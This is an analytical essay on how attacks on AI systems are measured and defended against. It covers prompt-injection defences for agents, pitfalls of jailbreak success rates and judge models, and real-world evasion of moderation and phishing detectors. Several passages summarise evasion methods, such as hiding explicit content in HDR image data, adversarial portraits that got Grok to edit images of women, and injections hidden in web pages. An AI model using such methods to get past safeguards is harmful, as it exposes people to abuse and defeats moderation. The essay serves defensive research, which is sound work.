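The software allows an action only if the inputs that control it reach a set level of authority. Combining a web page with the user's request therefore can't raise the page's authority. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of inputs by computer, found no exception, and extended the result to any number of inputs with a short proof. The guarantee holds only if the software labels each input correctly and nobody has tampered with it.

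None of 12 attempts by adaptive attackers to trigger a forbidden action succeeded. The proof is a better reason for confidence than these tests, which would be weak evidence alone because a system that failed on 10% of attempts would still block all 12 more than a quarter of the time.

The proof covers the model's actions but not what it writes. To protect the text, Shkolnikov's system has the model reduce each less trusted input to plain facts before using it, much as image purifiers regenerate a picture before classification. This defence stopped 94% of the fixed attacks and 87% of the adaptive ones. The drop could be chance, because the adaptive figure comes from 30 scenarios and the margins of error overlap. A separate attack that spread its instructions over several inputs failed in all 30 scenarios. The successful attacks changed the form of an answer, for example by turning a summary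 into a poem. In another setting, a false statement in a summary could do more damage than a change of form if the user acted on it.

Restricting actions also stops agents from doing some legitimate work. A genuine bill has its account number in the file too, so a strict rule blocks that payment unless the user confirms the number or the policy makes an exception. In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL kept the success rates of both attacks below 2% on all five models, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 66.7% to 26.3%. ROPE reduced that share by only 7 percentage points but let through a few more attacks. ROPE and *AutoDojo* share several authors, so an independent test of ROPE would be useful.

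Defences can reduce task completion much more when tasks are more open-ended. On AgentDyn, a newer set of tasks in software development, shopping and daily life, GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7% of ordinary tasks with Progent, compared with 46.7% without a defence. Progent restricts which tools the agent may use based on the user's request, but on these tasks it is often unclear which tools are needed until the agent has read something. ROPE did better, at 43.3%, with attacks succeeding less than 3% of the time. CaMeL needs detailed rules for each environment, and in an earlier test on AgentDyn it blocked every attack but completed none of the users' tasks.

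## What attack success rates show about real-world risk

A company choosing a defence needs to know how often real attackers will try, how often they will succeed and how much harm each success will do. An attack success rate bears only on how often they succeed, and it depends heavily on researchers' choices, such as whether to design attacks for the defence being tested. AgentDojo's fixed attacks beat the defence MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while attacks designed for it succeeded 96% of the time.

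### Which inputs count

Alecci and colleagues counted only images that a moderation service had flagged before they edited them:

ASR = flagged images that the service accepts after the edit ÷ all flagged images

OpenAI's service flagged 912 of 1,000 pornographic images and accepted the other 88. Inverting the colours got 74 of the flagged images (8.1%) past it. Someone who inverted all 1,000 would therefore get about 162 through, assuming the edit didn't make the service flag any of the 88. That means 16% of the images would reach the public, about twice the 8.1% success rate, which excludes images the service accepts without any edit.

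Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, sent edited photographs of 100 cats to four commercial services and counted an attack as successful if the top label was not "cat". Random noise, or black and white dots on at most 4% of the pixels, fooled Google, Microsoft and Clarifai nearly every time and Amazon about half the time. But this measure includes mistakes the services made without any attack. Microsoft's service recognised only 58 of the unedited cats and Amazon's recognised 99, so the unedited photographs would have had success rates of 42% and 1%.

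The success rate also depends on the kind of image. Inverting the colours got 21.5% of flagged memes past OpenAI's service and 34.7% of flagged images from a mixed set of sexual, violent and self-harm content, well above the rate for pornography. A platform would have to weight these figures by what its own users upload.

### What counts as success, and who decides

Goodman and Wei also blended each cat with a background picture. This worked almost every time when the cat made up only 10 to 20% of the blend. They say people can still see the cat, but they didn't test this. A service that names something in the background instead has arguably not made a mistake. *EvoHarmBench* (2026), a test of content moderation, counts an evasion only if the message stays readable, which is closer to what a spammer needs.

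In studies of language models, another model often judges whether an attack worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out how the judge's mistakes change the result:

average measured ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, and a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the second.

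A judge's mistakes matter most when a defence works well. If 1% of attacks actually succeed, a judge that correctly flags 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones will report a success rate of nearly 6%, and most of the successes it reports will be failed attacks. The difference between defences that score 3% and 6% may therefore be due more to the judge's errors than to the defences themselves.

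The requests in a test may not be harmful either. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from an earlier study comparing jailbreaks, all supposed to break AI companies' rules. Some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly permitted. The models in the earlier study answered 31 to 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak, and that study counted these answers as successes.

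### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each test must measure its quantity accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

They find this mistake in Huang and colleagues' comparison of two jailbreaks. Generation Exploitation leaves the request as it is and varies how randomly the model chooses its words. It succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, while GCG succeeded on 31%. But for each request, Generation Exploitation drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392. GCG got one answer. If each answer has only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of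 the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each of the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times without a jailbreak, using very random sampling. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on this model with about the same number of attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and judges sometimes mistake confused answers for harmful ones, so the 83% may be too high. It is still high enough that a new jailbreak should have to beat plain repetition before its designers credit the design for its success. Chameleon's comparison with static attacks doesn't meet that standard.

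Two rates for the same service can also measure different things. Black and white dots fooled Google's image recognition nearly every time in 2019, and got 32% of pornographic images past its moderation service in 2026. The difference doesn't show that Google's defences improved, because the 2019 test required the label "cat", the 2026 test required a warning about sexual content, and the two used different noise settings.

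The same standard term can describe attackers with different access. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) quotes two papers with "black-box" attackers, one with no data resembling the target's and the other with ready-made models for the same task. Having such models can determine whether an attack works at all, since O-Attack fooled commercial models most of the time using only public models.

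Few studies state what the attacker could spend. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's own work. *Moderator* (2024), which tests a filter for image generators, does set a budget. Its 32 participants had 15 attempts per task and were paid $1, plus another $1 for getting past the filter. About 65% failed. This is useful evidence about casual users, but someone who makes a living from banned images would try much harder.

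### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that an attack succeeds in 10% of single attempts. If every attempt on every input has an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one success in K attempts on the same input is

1 − (1 − 0.1)ᴷ

For 100 attempts this is 99.997%. But the 10% could also come from a system that always fails on a tenth of inputs and always resists on the rest. Repetition is useless against that system, and 100 attempts succeed on the same tenth of inputs as one attempt did. The middle row of this table shows a system between the two:

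| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every input | 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% |
| 20% on half the inputs, 0% on the rest | 10% | 44.6% | 50.0% |
| 100% on a tenth of inputs, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If each attempt on input i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the success rate after K attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ over all inputs. For a given average probability p, this rate is highest when every input is equally vulnerable, so 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ is an upper limit for an attacker who merely repeats the same attack. In CAISI's hijacking tests, the success rate rose from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts, below the limit of almost exactly 100%. An attacker who learns from each answer can exceed the limit because the chance of success rises from one attempt to the next.

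A system can move from one row of the table to another without any change in its single-attempt rate. When Chouldechova and colleagues made Llama 2's choice of words more random, the average success rate for one answer stayed near 20% except at the most extreme settings. But the chances became more even across requests, as many vulnerable requests became less likely to succeed and others went from almost no chance to a small one. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers therefore rose considerably.

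How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants to post one particular picture has a 90% chance of never succeeding against the system in the last row. A spammer who sends 100 different pictures once each can expect about ten to get through against the system in any row.

Even if 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, another 100 attempts would include at least one success about 95% of the time.

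### From a success rate to an expected loss

A high success rate for an adaptive attack refutes a claim that the system withstands that kind of attacker, even if nobody has tried the attack outside a laboratory. A low rate for a fixed attack establishes little, as the twelve broken language-model defences showed. To estimate harm, one needs more than either rate:

expected loss = attacks attempted × share that get past the model × share of those that do harm × loss each time

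An attack success rate estimates only the share of attacks that get past the model. The share that cause harm can be much smaller, as with the web agents that often read hidden text but rarely acted on it.

A phishing page that gets past a detector still has to fool a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed 470 people screenshots of genuine pages mixed with phishing pages. For half of the people, the phishing pages were ordinary ones. For the rest, they were pages that had evaded a detector, some made by the researchers and some by real criminals. Three of the four types of alteration the researchers used fooled people about as often as ordinary phishing. People noticed the fourth, added spelling mistakes, significantly more often. They also recognised the criminals' evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing, so changes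 that help a page evade a detector can make it less likely to fool people.

People who know that a study is about phishing are probably more careful than usual. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) didn't tell its 126 participants what it was testing. Some real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector fooled most of them, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognised others. Two evasive pages that count equally in a success rate can therefore differ greatly in the harm they do.

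Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, multiply the probability of an attack by its cost to decide when a robust model is worth its lower accuracy. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, that the robust model is no less accurate under attack than otherwise, and that all mistakes cost the same. The robust model then breaks even if its loss of accuracy z is

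z = A · p

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, a company should accept a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy much more than that. In a CIFAR-10 test in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, it lowered accuracy on clean images from 93.1% to 82.6% and raised accuracy under PGD attacks from 2.3% to 51.6%. At these rates, the adversarially trained model makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about one input in six is an attack. If a mistake caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the model reduces total harm once more than about one input in 470 is an attack.

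Raff and colleagues accept that costs can differ this much. An honest borrower who wrongly gets a loan may repay it, while a fraudster may move the money abroad. They still advise most companies against using robust models, partly because training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. They recommend changing the system around the model instead. But their calculation uses a fixed frequency of attacks, and fraudsters will probably try more often once they know a model is easy to fool.

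### Attackers outside the laboratory

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which staff had to check by hand. The vast majority of these pages simply looked unlike anything in the detector's training data.

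They also collected 100 pages that did show signs of evasion. The phishers had blurred or cropped logos, misspelled words and added background patterns. Criminals have used such tricks for decades, and none of them requires computing a gradient.

This is good evidence that crude evasion is common, but weak evidence that optimised attacks are absent. Draganovic and colleagues describe a detector that blocks pages when its confidence is high, accepts them when it is low, and sends only those in between to staff. A well-optimised attack should produce low confidence, so the detector would accept the page without staff seeing it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and call for forensic methods that could. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) still cited their work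 to support the statement that there was no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied pornographic images that advertisers of illegal services had altered to evade detectors. Unlike most laboratory attackers, these advertisers add obvious noise, odd shapes, transparent boxes and changes of colour. They only have to keep the picture attractive and the advertisement readable. Laboratory tests that limit changes to 8 brightness levels may therefore understate what such attackers can do.

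*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes a costlier case from 2018, when two fraudsters beat a Chinese face-recognition system that guarded tax services. They animated high-definition photographs with a deepfake app and fed the result to the system through a phone modified to bypass its camera. Their shell company then issued fake tax invoices. The system didn't limit the number of attempts, so they could rely on trial and error.

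Attackers have also begun to plant instructions for language models in web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. A few recurring templates accounted for most of the injections, so the typical injection on the web is a fixed attack. The count doesn't show how many worked, and some came from website owners with their own reasons to interfere with AI tools.

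Attackers often have an easier option than perturbing an image. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) uses image files that contain both an ordinary picture and data for high-dynamic-range (HDR) screens, which display brighter and darker tones. The ordinary version looks harmless, but the HDR version shows sexual content. Six commercial moderation services caught all the explicit pictures when they received the HDR content directly, but none when it was hidden in these files. Like image-scaling attacks, this attack exploits a step before the model, so a more robust classifier would not stop it.

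Phishers can likewise hide a page's content from the scanner. According to Help Net Security's *PhishLumos* (2026), researchers responded by looking for addresses that share infrastructure. Starting from 600 suspicious addresses, they found 192,407 more in six months, and at least one security scanner later flagged 92% of those. Their method is less effective when criminals use new infrastructure for each campaign, which presumably costs the criminals more.

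### The dispute over realistic threat models

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that researchers allow attackers too much and defenders too little. Its main example is *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records* (2023), which describes an attack on software that looks for staff who open patients' records improperly. The attacker is a doctor or nurse with full access to the detection model, who makes extra requests to disguise the improper one. The extra requests always went undetected when the attacker knew all of a week's roughly 82,500 accesses, but only 25% of the time when the attacker knew 30% of them.

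Even 30% is about 24,700 accesses, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week. Doctors may open each record several times, but that would not make up for a difference of more than a hundredfold. Realistically, the attacker would need help from the hospital's IT staff, who could bypass the detector anyway.

A deployed model also has other defences around it. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the first layers of Facebook's spam detection block mass attacks, including those that rely on many queries, before most messages reach the deep-learning model. The final decision draws on several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer may not learn which change worked. Most research papers test a model on its own, where each query gets an immediate answer.

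To show how detectable an attack can be, *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* ran the Square Attack 100 times against an adversarially trained classifier protected by a version of the Blacklight detector. The attack succeeded before being detected only 13 times. But the detector stored just 50 queries, so an attacker who sent enough harmless queries between the suspicious ones could displace those from storage and succeed almost every time. The paper argues that this takes longer, costs more and requires a good guess about how many queries the detector stores.

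However, the number of queries doesn't fully measure the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608, but the third-place team submitted first and the winners submitted last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also quote a security executive who says that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace, not the optimisation.

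The opposing view goes back to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which argues that artificially limiting an attacker's computing power is not meaningful and that defences must withstand attacks nobody has developed yet. Attackers choose crude methods because they still work. If moderation services start reading HDR files and scanners start detecting hidden phishing pages, the next easiest method may be an optimised perturbation.

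That method is also becoming easier to use. Free software libraries already contain the standard attacks, and language models can now write and revise prompt injections without a human expert. Raff and colleagues themselves ask how dangerous attacks could become once machine learning automates the search for weaknesses. An attacker may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who runs the same search without them, by trying random changes to a file and keeping the best.

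The argument from visibility is strongest against attacks that need feedback. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* states that adversarial attacks must first send several probing queries, but images made on surrogate models, such as O-Attack's, don't require them. The paper concedes that only a robust model will help once an attacker has such an input ready.

Optimised perturbations can also defeat a filter that protects real people. After users used Grok to generate millions of sexual deepfakes, mostly of women, in late 2025, the platform X introduced stricter moderation for edits to pictures of women. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested this moderation with AI-generated portraits of ten women and ten men, altering each woman's picture so that a model would take it for one of the men's. Grok accepted 81% of requests to edit the altered pictures. The test doesn't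 show that anyone has used the method to harass a real woman, but people had already made sexual deepfakes by easier means, so the motive exists.
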